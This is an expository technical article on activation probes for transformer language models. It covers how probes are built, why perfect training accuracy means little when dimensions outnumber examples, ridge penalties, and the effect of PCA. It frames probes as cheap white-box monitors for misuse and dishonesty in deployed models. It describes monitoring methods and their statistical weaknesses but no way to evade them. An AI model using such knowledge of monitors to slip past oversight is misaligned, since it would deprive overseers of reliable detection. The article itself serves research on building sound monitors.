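# Reliability of small classifiers trained on transformer activations, and the effect of dimensionality reduction

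## How a probe on transformer activations is built

A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a property of a text from a larger neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. The larger network is usually a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and it stays fixed while the probe is trained. The property might be whether a statement is false, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. If the probe predicts the property well, the activations contain some information about it, and the probe can also serve as a detector that needs little compute.

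A transformer computes thousands of numbers for every piece of text, but researchers often have a few hundred labelled texts or fewer from which to learn which numbers matter. With so many numbers and so few texts, a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the property it is meant to detect.

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who trained a separate classifier on the output of each layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because each measures one spot without changing what it measures. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error on validation images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Some layers of another network produced hundreds of thousands of features, so they kept a random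 1,000 for each probe. They warned that a probe with too many features could overfit so badly that its measurements would be meaningless.

Probes have since moved from research into operation, so a probe's mistake can now let an attack through or block an ordinary customer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses to screen requests to its Gemini models for misuse. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic, intended to let a probe stop a request before the model produces its next word. Lindsey, at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it out. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy white-box monitoring, which inspects activations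 directly. Probes are among the white-box methods that require the least computation.

### Layers, the residual stream and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It begins by turning each token into a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, $d$ is 8,192. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 80 in that model, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to depend on whether "river" stood before it. The feed-forward part works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their results to the vector, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

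$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to the vector. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per possible next token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written here as $x$. Most probes read from the residual stream because, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. Anything a late layer uses from an early one must therefore pass through the stream, though possibly at a different token from the one a researcher has picked. The stream can also contain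 information that no later layer uses.

### From labelled texts to a score

Building a probe starts with $n$ texts, each labeled 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the texts from templates, for example by pairing cities with right and wrong countries. When a property is harder to put in a template, researchers often have another language model write the texts. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write messages about high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then discarded those it graded as ambiguous.

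Labels need more care when they describe a property of the model rather than of the text. For example, a false answer is dishonest only if the model could have given the right one. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) therefore trained their honesty probes only on questions that the model answered correctly under neutral prompting.

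Next, the researcher runs one forward pass of the transformer on each text and saves the activations, because fitting a probe means going over the same data many times. Alain and Bengio, for example, could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read stored features for 6,000 images a second from disk.

The researcher then picks a layer, usually one in the middle, because early layers mostly reflect surface features of the text and the last ones are closely tied to the choice of the next word. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by five-fold cross-validation. They split the training texts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then declined slowly. Marks and Tegmark found that their plots of true and false statements hardly changed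 across a wide band of middle layers, which suggests that the exact layer often matters less than one might expect.

The choice of token can matter more. A text of 50 tokens has 50 activations at the chosen layer, but the probe must produce a single score. One option is to use the activation at a single token. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of each statement. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

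The alternative is pooling, which combines all the tokens. Suppose a probe scores the three tokens of a text at 1, 7 and 1. The last-token score is 1, the mean is 3 and the maximum is 7, so the same probe might flag the text or pass it depending on the pooling. The mean can dilute a short dangerous passage in a long document, and the maximum can fire on one alarming word in a harmless one. Even "maximum" is ambiguous: McKenzie and colleagues score every token and keep the highest score, while Tyagi and Heimersheim combine the activations first and score the result. (For the mean, with a linear probe, the order makes no difference.)

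No pooling rule is best in every case. McKenzie and colleagues got consistently poor results from the last token, plausibly because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. The research group EleutherAI found that the mean generally did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and generally did worse on another.

Many researchers then standardise the activations. For each of the $d$ coordinates, they subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, both computed over the training texts, so all coordinates vary on the same scale. Without this step, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate some kinds of probe. Researchers must use the same averages and standard deviations for new texts, because recomputing them on the test texts would let information about those texts into the measurement.

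Fitting produces a rule that turns an activation into a score. Acting on scores also requires a threshold, and where to set it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on validation data, separate from the training and test texts, by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic had weight 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about security 2. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate would affect many users.

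Scoring a new text with a trained probe takes almost no extra computation, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a mean-pooled probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate pass through the model needs about 140 billion.

### Three linear probes

A linear probe scores an activation $x$ by multiplying each coordinate by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant: $w^\top x + b$. The weight vector $w$ is a direction in the $d$-dimensional space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Linear probes are based on the hypothesis that transformers represent many properties as directions spread over many coordinates. The three common linear probes all have this form but differ in the method used to find $w$.

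Logistic regression passes the score through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and treats the result as a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

The fitting procedure searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the label of text $i$. The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. In practice most researchers add a ridge penalty, a cost on the squared size of the weights. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Alain and Bengio valued this property enough to hold off from more complicated probes.

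The difference of class means needs no search at all. With $\mu_+$ for the average activation of the texts with label 1 and $\mu_-$ for the average of those with label 0, the direction is

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Linear discriminant analysis corrects that direction for the way activations vary within each class:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean. It measures how much each coordinate varies, and which coordinates vary together, for reasons unrelated to the label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the probe's weight on directions where this variation is large. When $n$ is smaller than $d$, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the researcher must either modify it or first compress the activations, often with principal component analysis (PCA).

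The correction is not always desirable. Marks and Tegmark consider a transformer that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, non-perpendicular direction. Logistic regression adjusts its direction to cancel the unrelated feature, which may help on texts from the same source but moves the probe away from the truth direction. The uncorrected difference of means stays on the truth direction if the unrelated feature is balanced between the classes. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the corrected version only on data that resembles the training data.

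### Attention probes, small networks and decoders

An attention probe learns its own pooling. It has two weight vectors, $q$ and $v$. For a text with token activations $x_1, \dots, x_S$ it computes

$$f = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_s \,(v^\top x_s), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp(q^\top x_s)}{\sum_{t=1}^{S}\exp(q^\top x_t)}$$

The vector $v$ scores each token for the property, and $q$ determines the token's weight $\alpha_s$. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the scores. McKenzie and colleagues describe a message about a signal jammer that the probe wrongly classed as low-stakes. The word "jammer" scored high for stakes, but the largest weights fell on "research" and "purposes". Some versions add up several such averages, called heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$. In EleutherAI's tests, eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, while the results with one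 head were mixed.

A small nonlinear probe adds a layer between the activation and the score, for example $f = u^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + c)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It can detect combinations that no single direction captures, such as "one of these two features but not both", but it has more adjustable weights. At $d = 8{,}192$, a linear probe has 8,193 weights, and a network with 100 intermediate units has more than 800,000. The training loss is also no longer convex, so the result depends on the random starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. A decoder predicts a number or a structure instead of a class. To predict a number such as the year of an event, it can keep the linear form $w^\top x + b$ and minimise the squared error. To recover the grammatical tree of a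 sentence, it can learn a matrix $B$ such that $\lVert B(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2$ approximates the number of steps in the tree between words $i$ and $j$. The measure of success for a decoder is therefore an error or a correlation.

### Four texts worked by hand

Suppose a transformer had activations with only two coordinates, and a researcher wanted to separate true statements from false ones. The activations in this table are invented. The last three columns show the scores from the three linear probes, leaving out the constants because they don't affect the ranking.

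| Statement | Label | Activation | Difference of means | Discriminant analysis | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | (6, 5) | 12 | 18 | 7 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | 1 | (2, 1) | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Chicago is in Canada | 0 | (3, 5) | 6 | −6 | 1 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The true statements have mean (4, 3) and the false ones (2, 3), so the difference of means is $w = (2, 0)$. The score for Paris is $2 \times 6 + 0 \times 5 = 12$, and the other scores in that column are computed the same way.

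For discriminant analysis, subtract each class's mean from its members. This leaves (2, 2) and (−2, −2) for the true statements, (1, 2) and (−1, −2) for the false. Averaging the squares and products of these deviations gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ -3 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ -6 \end{pmatrix}$$

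The second coordinate gets a large negative weight even though both classes average exactly 3 on it and it carries no information about truth by itself. Within each class, it rises and falls with the first coordinate, so subtracting it removes variation that would otherwise obscure the difference between the classes. A large weight is therefore poor evidence that a coordinate carries information about the property.

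Without a penalty, the weights of a logistic regression keep growing on these data, because a straight line can separate the classes and larger weights always lower the loss slightly. The direction of the weights still converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which here is (2, −1).

Researchers commonly compare probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require a fixed threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two true and two false statements make four such pairs. Under the difference of means, Paris (12) scores above both Chicago (6) and Hanoi (2), while Tokyo (4) scores above Hanoi but below Chicago. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The other two probes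 order every pair correctly and reach 1. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the threshold. The difference of means classifies two statements correctly with a threshold of 5 and three with a threshold of 3.

The AUROC's independence from the threshold also limits its value as a guide to practice. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets, but the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases when the threshold was set for 1% false alarms.

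### Four claims behind a good score

People cite a high score in support of four claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the probe fits its training data. The two perfect scores in the table support only this claim, because the probes ranked the same statements they were trained on. A line in a plane can separate many arrangements of four points whatever the labels mean, and a probe with thousands of coordinates has far more freedom to fit its data.

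To claim that a probe predicts new data of the same kind, a researcher needs to test it on texts from the same source that were not used to fit the probe or to choose its layer, pooling or threshold. In the example, these would be statements about other cities, worded the same way.

Testing a probe on other kinds of data is more demanding. A probe might do well on statements about cities by detecting how closely a city and a country are associated. "Paris is not in France" involves the same association but is false, so such a probe would fail on negated statements even if it does well on the original ones. Marks and Tegmark included negations and statements on unrelated topics, such as Spanish vocabulary, partly to catch this.

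Prediction alone can't establish the remaining claim, that the transformer itself uses what the probe reads. That requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt containing the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one activation with its counterpart from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Some of the influential activations were at the end of the statement, where Marks and Tegmark went on to train their probes. But this swap changes all $d$ coordinates at once, so it shows only that the model uses something in that activation. Connecting the effect to a particular probe requires changing the activation along that probe's direction alone.

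## Linear separability when dimensions outnumber examples

A perfect score on the training texts is weak evidence that a probe is reliable, and it becomes weaker as the number of dimensions $d$ grows relative to the number of texts $n$. Two classes of activations are linearly separable if some hyperplane has one class entirely on one side and the other class entirely on the other. (A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface of dimension $d-1$ in general.) For a linear probe, this means that some $w$ and $b$ make the score $w^\top x + b$ positive for all texts labelled 1 and negative for all texts labelled 0. When dimensions outnumber texts, such a hyperplane almost always exists, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

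### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can split

With two classes, there are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ points. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a count of the labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can split:

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

Here $\binom{n-1}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ objects from $n-1$, which is zero when $i$ exceeds $n-1$. The points must be in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. In three dimensions, for example, no three points may lie in one plane through the origin. The count is the same for every arrangement that meets this condition, and points with random noise in every coordinate meet it with probability 1. According to Cover and Efron, Steiner proved an equivalent theorem in two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli later extended it to $d$ dimensions.

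Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first $n$ points that a hyperplane can split, and add a new point. If some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. If none does, the new point can only go on one side, and the labelling extends in one way. To count the labellings that extend in two ways, note that a hyperplane forced through the new point has one degree of freedom fewer. It can therefore split as many labellings of the old points as a hyperplane in $d-1$ dimensions could. This gives

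$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1),$$

and repeating the step from a single point, which has two labellings, produces the sum above.

For ten points in three dimensions, the count is $2(1+9+36) = 92$ of 1,024 labellings, or 9%. The recursion gives the same number, because a plane can split 74 labellings of nine points and 18 of those extend to the tenth point in two ways, for a total of $74 + 18 = 92$. In five dimensions the count is $2(1+9+36+84+126) = 512$, exactly half. In ten dimensions the count includes all 1,024 labellings.

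Probes usually include the constant $b$, so their hyperplanes needn't pass through the origin. Including $b$ is equivalent to adding a dimension in which every activation has the coordinate 1. The four statements about cities in the worked example had two coordinates each, so the count for them uses $d = 3$, and a line can split $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions put Paris and Hanoi in one class and Tokyo and Chicago in the other. Two of the probes reached a perfect AUROC on those statements, but a probe could have done the same with almost any other labels.

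### Four hundred texts

Dividing Cover's count by $2^n$ gives the probability that a hyperplane can separate $n$ randomly labelled points, which equals the probability that $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $d$ heads. Mehlig (2019) points out in *Artificial Neural Networks* that this probability is exactly ½ when $n = 2d$, and that for large $d$ it drops steeply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around that point. If randomly labelled points arrive one by one, the number a hyperplane can separate before the first failure averages $2d$. In Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ is 4,096, so a linear probe could fit random labels on about 8,000 texts.

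Suppose a researcher has 400 labelled examples, each with activations of $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions. The probability that random labels are linearly separable equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in 399 fair coin tosses. That probability is 1 here, so a hyperplane can split all $2^{400}$ labellings. If the researcher first compresses the activations to $k$ dimensions without looking at the labels, for example with PCA, $k$ replaces $d$. The number of heads in 399 tosses averages 199.5 with a standard deviation of about 10, so random labels usually stop being separable just below $k = 200$ and are almost never separable at $k = 170$. For $n$ examples, Orhan's normal approximation to the probability simplifies to $\Phi\big((2k-n)/\sqrt{n}\big)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

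A probe that cannot separate random labels perfectly can still fit noise, for example by getting 80% of them right in training. The right-hand column of this table gives the approximate training accuracy, $\Phi\big(\sqrt{k/(n-k)}\big)$, of a linear probe that minimises squared error on random labels, assuming that no text has unusual influence on the fit.

| Dimensions kept, $k$ | Probability that a hyperplane splits 400 random labels | Training accuracy on random labels |
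|---|---|---|
| 220 | 98% | 87% |
| 200 | 50% | 84% |
| 180 | 2% | 82% |
| 150 | less than one in a million | 78% |
| 100 | practically zero | 72% |
| 20 | practically zero | 59% |

Training accuracy therefore means little unless $k$ is well under $n/2$, and even with 20 dimensions it is still nine percentage points above chance.

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the smallest dimension of a random subspace in which a given labelling of the activations is still separable. For random labels on $n$ examples, this dimension is around $n/2$, so a much smaller value is evidence that the labels follow some structure in the activations. The measure needs no trained probe and no split into training and test texts. The paper presents this as an advantage because probes can have misleadingly high accuracy in high dimensions. But without test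 texts, the measure describes only the activations used to compute it. A nuisance feature such as text length would also lower the value if it tracked the label.

### Perfect in training, chance on new texts

When labels are random, extra dimensions can raise a probe's training accuracy but not its expected accuracy on new texts. If each label comes from a coin toss, the label of a new text is independent of everything in the training data, so no rule can be right more than half the time on average. A probe that separates 400 such labels without error will still get about 200 of the next 400 right.

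Experiments with shuffled labels are consistent with this. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. AUROC on held-out data averaged 0.488 with shuffled training labels, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling the labels reduced accuracy on a three-way task to an average of 0.332 across 13 models, almost exactly a third.

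A probe can still generalize when its training data are separable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on only 100 prompts with $d = 8{,}192$, so they could fit any labels perfectly, and training accuracy could not show whether a probe was useful. The probes used Llama-3.3-70B's activations on prompts involving value conflicts to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question or do something else, such as answer. On held-out prompts, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so that chance is 0.5) reached 0.87 at the best layer.

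### Why logistic regression has no finite solution

When the data are separable, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression keep growing during training. Doubling a separating $w$ and $b$ doubles every score without moving the hyperplane. Each doubling brings the loss closer to zero but never to zero, so no finite $w$ minimises it.

For example, the direction $(2, -1)$ with constant $-2$ separates the four statements, with a total cross-entropy loss of 0.95. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 2 lowers the loss to 0.38, and multiplying them by 10 lowers it to 0.00014.

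In practice, the software stops training when it reaches an iteration limit or when the improvements fall below a set threshold. The size of the weights and the predicted probabilities therefore depend on the stopping rule as well as the data. The probabilities drift towards 0 and 1 during training, which makes the probe look far more certain than 400 texts could justify.

The maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the finite $w$ and $b$ that minimise the unpenalised loss, exists only if the classes overlap. Classes overlap when no hyperplane separates them, even if some points are allowed to lie exactly on it. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, attribute this condition for existence to a theorem of Albert and Anderson. Standard software can check a dataset for separability by solving a linear programme, a type of optimisation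 problem.

The data used in probing usually appear to be linearly separable. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a separating hyperplane at each of 28 layers on six datasets and found one in 152 of the 168 combinations. Their solver didn't always converge, so they treat this number as a diagnostic, not proof.

### The threshold when labels carry a signal

Cover's probability applies to labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Real labels usually do, which makes separation easier. Candès and Sur worked out how much easier, for normally distributed activations whose labels follow a logistic model: the probability of label 1 is $\sigma(\beta_0 + \beta^\top x)$ for some true weights $\beta$. They let $n$ and $d$ grow together while the ratio $d/n$ approaches a constant. Below a threshold $h$ for that ratio, logistic regression has a finite solution with probability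 approaching 1. Above it, the probability approaches 0. The threshold is

$$h = \min_{t_0,\,t_1}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big(t_0 Y + t_1 Y X - Z\big)_+^2\big]$$

$X$ and $Z$ are independent standard normal variables, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The label $Y$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(\beta_0 + \gamma X)$ and −1 otherwise, where $\gamma$ is the signal strength (the standard deviation of $\beta^\top x$).

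The idea behind the formula is to rotate the space so that one coordinate, $X$, contains all of the signal and the other $d-1$ contain only noise. A probe using only $X$ and a constant will misclassify some training examples. The data are separable if adding some combination of the noise coordinates corrects all of those errors. A stronger signal leaves fewer errors, so fewer noise coordinates are enough to correct them.

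With no signal and equal classes, the minimum is at $t_0 = t_1 = 0$ and $h = 1/2$, which matches Cover's result. Unequal classes lower the threshold. With 90% of the labels in one class and no signal, $h$ is 0.255, so 400 texts become separable at about 102 dimensions instead of 200. This matters for probes meant to detect rare behaviour, because their training sets often contain few positives. In simulations with 4,000 examples and this imbalance, Candès and Sur found a finite solution in every run with $d/n$ below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. As the signal becomes infinitely strong, $h$ falls to zero. Separable training data can therefore result from a strong signal or from too many dimensions, and a researcher can't determine which from separability alone.

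The threshold doesn't depend on the covariance of the activations, as long as they vary at least slightly in every direction. Stretching or squeezing the space moves the separating hyperplanes but doesn't create or destroy any. Transformer activations barely vary along many directions, and each of these directions counts as much toward separability as the one along which they vary most.

Statisticians have developed corrections for the biased weights that logistic regression produces in high dimensions. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) explains that these corrections work only when the regression has a finite solution. For most probes, it probably doesn't.

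### The ridge penalty

The standard remedy is the ridge penalty. Writing the labels as $\tilde y_i = 1$ or $-1$, ridge logistic regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-\tilde y_i (w^\top x_i + b)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the average cross-entropy loss, and the second is the penalty, with strength $\lambda$. Scaling up a separating $w$ still lowers the first term, but by less and less, while the penalty rises faster and faster. For any $\lambda > 0$ there is a single best $w$, and it is finite.

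Changing $\lambda$ also moves the probe's direction between two extremes. When $\lambda$ is close to zero and the data are separable, the direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights become so small that all examples influence them about equally, and the direction approaches the difference of class means.

Ridge also affects directions unequally. A probe needs a large weight to use a direction along which activations hardly vary, and ridge penalizes large weights. Keeping only the first $k$ principal components has a stronger effect, because it removes the low-variance directions entirely. Both methods suppress low-variance directions even when the property lies along one of them.

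Training accuracy is unreliable even with a penalty. At $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 400$, a small $\lambda$ keeps the weights finite, but they still separate random labels perfectly. Researchers therefore choose both $\lambda$ and the layer without using the test texts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used nested cross-validation, splitting each training portion again to select the penalty.

### RAPTOR

Gao and colleagues use this simple method in RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe) to find directions for steering, which means adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. For each layer, they standardise the activations using only the training texts, then try 100 values of the ridge penalty $\lambda$ spread over six orders of magnitude. They keep the value with the best validation accuracy and refit the probe on the training and validation texts together.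 Finally, they convert the weights back to the original coordinates and scale the weight vector to length 1.

They compared it with two more elaborate methods. Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS) estimates a distribution over directions instead of a single direction, and xRFM derives a direction from a nonlinear predictor. They used seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and six datasets on topics such as sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and factual truth. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing.

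| Method | Mean accuracy at the best layer, 42 settings | RAPTOR's record against it | Directional stability, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 87.4% | – | 0.87–0.98 |
| xRFM | 87.1% | 20 wins, 6 ties, 16 losses | 0.73–0.83 |
| GCS | 85.4% | 41 wins, 1 tie | 0.93–0.99 |

RAPTOR is more accurate than GCS by a small but very consistent margin, and practically as accurate as xRFM. Gao and colleagues picked each method's best layer by its test accuracy, so all three averages are probably a little high. RAPTOR also trained faster than both. A researcher gives up little by using a well-tuned linear probe, at least on these datasets.

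For the stability column, Gao and colleagues retrained 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the examples, and averaged the absolute cosine similarity between the resulting directions. A score of 1 means that all runs found the same axis, and 0 means that the axes were perpendicular. GCS was more stable than RAPTOR in all six combinations of model and dataset, so the paper's closing claim of "superior directional stability" holds only against xRFM. The test is also lenient because any two runs share about four-fifths of their examples.

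*From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted directions on two separate halves of its data, with 50 prompts in each. The two ridge directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, while the two differences of class means reached 0.82. Yet both kinds of direction separated held-out prompts about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. With so few examples, many different directions predict the labels well, so good prediction doesn't show that a probe has found a particular one. This matters to a researcher who wants to interpret the direction or steer along it, though it may not matter to one who only wants a detector.

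Gao and colleagues also analyse an idealised case that explains how this can happen. Activations are normally distributed, labels follow a logistic model with one true direction, and $n$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio. The learned weight vector then has a component of length $a$ along the true direction and a component of length $r$ perpendicular to it, which is noise from the particular sample. Test accuracy depends on the probe only through $a/r$. It is 50% when the ratio is zero, and rises with the ratio towards a ceiling set by the randomness of the labels. If two probes come from independent samples, their noise components are nearly perpendicular to each other, and so

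$$\cos(w_1, w_2) \approx \frac{a^2}{a^2 + r^2}, \qquad \cos(w_1, w_{\text{true}}) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+r^2}}$$

For normally distributed activations, a direction's similarity to its target is the square root of the similarity between the directions from the two halves. If this applied to the halves of 50 prompts, the similarity of 0.29 between the ridge directions would mean that each has a similarity of about 0.54 to its target. For the difference-of-means directions, 0.82 would imply about 0.91. These are rough guides, because real activations aren't normally distributed and the two methods may have different targets.

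For a given signal strength and penalty, $a$ and $r$ depend on $n$ and $d$ only through $n/d$, so doubling both the texts and the dimensions should leave accuracy unchanged. To test this on real activations, Gao and colleagues trained probes on six fractions of the data in 12 settings, and compared held-out accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. The median correlation was 0.90. This is weaker evidence for the theory than 0.90 suggests, because they report the best correlation over all values of $\lambda$, and almost any sensible theory predicts that more data helps. More importantly, $d$ was constant within each setting, so $n$ and $n/d$ rose together, and the experiment can't show that the ratio matters more than the number of texts. Testing that would require varying the number of dimensions while keeping the texts the same.

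## What principal component analysis does to activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to change the number of dimensions while keeping the texts the same. It replaces the $d$ coordinates of each activation with $k$ new ones that preserve as much of the variance as $k$ coordinates can. PCA does not use the labels, so it can discard the direction that a probe needs.

### The algorithm

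For the activations of $n$ texts at one layer, the steps are:

1. Compute the average activation $\mu$ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Optionally, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.
3. Stack the results as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ and compute its singular value decomposition, $X = USV^\top$.
4. Keep the first $k$ columns of $V$ and make them the rows of a $k \times d$ matrix $W$.
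5. Project each activation: $z = W(x-\mu)$, with $x - \mu$ also divided by the standard deviations if step 2 was used.

The columns of $V$ are the principal components, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The activations vary most along the first component, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier ones. $S$ contains the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, and component $j$ accounts for a share $s_j^2 / \sum_i s_i^2$ of the total variance. Because the rows of $X$ sum to zero, at most $n-1$ components have nonzero variance.

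For the four statements about cities, the average activation is (3, 3). The first component is roughly (0.68, 0.74) and the second (0.74, −0.68).

| Statement | Label | First component (90% of variance) | Second component (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | 1 | −2.1 | 0.6 |
| Chicago is in Canada | 0 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | 0 | −2.8 | −0.1 |

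With $k = 1$, the true and false statements are interleaved and the AUROC is 0.75. The second component, which PCA would drop, separates them perfectly.

### Why projection cannot create separability

The example shows that PCA can destroy linear separability. It can never create it. Suppose a probe with weights $w_z$ and constant $b$ separates the classes after projection. Substituting $z = W(x-\mu)$ into its score gives

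$$w_z^\top z + b = (W^\top w_z)^\top x + \big(b - (W^\top w_z)^\top \mu\big).$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the original activations, with weights $W^\top w_z$. It gives each text the same score as the probe on the projected activations, so it separates the classes whenever that probe does. Therefore, if no hyperplane separates the original activations, none can separate the projected ones. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare probes trained in different PCA spaces.

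The proof works for any linear map, including standardisation and random projection, but not for nonlinear steps such as scaling each activation to length 1.

PCA can make a probe's success at separating the classes more informative. By Cover's function-counting theorem, 400 randomly labelled texts are almost never linearly separable in 20 dimensions, so separating the classes on the first 20 components is evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

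### Why test accuracy can still rise

Many hyperplanes may separate the training texts, but most of them classify new texts poorly. PCA can help by ruling out many of the poor hyperplanes.

Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates varies with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The class averages differ by 3 along one direction and are equal along all the others. The best possible probe would classify 93% of new texts correctly. A researcher with 200 texts per class computes the difference of class means, and each coordinate of the result has a random error of about 0.1. Together, the errors along the 4,095 uninformative directions have length $0.1 \times \sqrt{4095} \approx 6.4$, more than twice the length of the signal. With $a = 3$ for the signal and $r = 6.4$ for the noise, test accuracy is

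$$\Phi\!\left(1.5 \cdot \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+r^2}}\right) \approx 74\%.$$

If the researcher first reduces the activations to 20 dimensions that include the informative one, $r$ falls to about 0.44. Training accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 94%, but test accuracy rises to 93%. This improvement requires PCA to keep the informative direction.

### Keeping every component

When $n$ is smaller than $d$, keeping all $n-1$ principal components gives exactly the same ridge probe as not using PCA. Any weight vector is the sum of a part inside the space spanned by the centred training activations and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds the same constant, which $b$ can absorb, to every training score, but it also increases the penalty, so the best weight vector has no perpendicular part.

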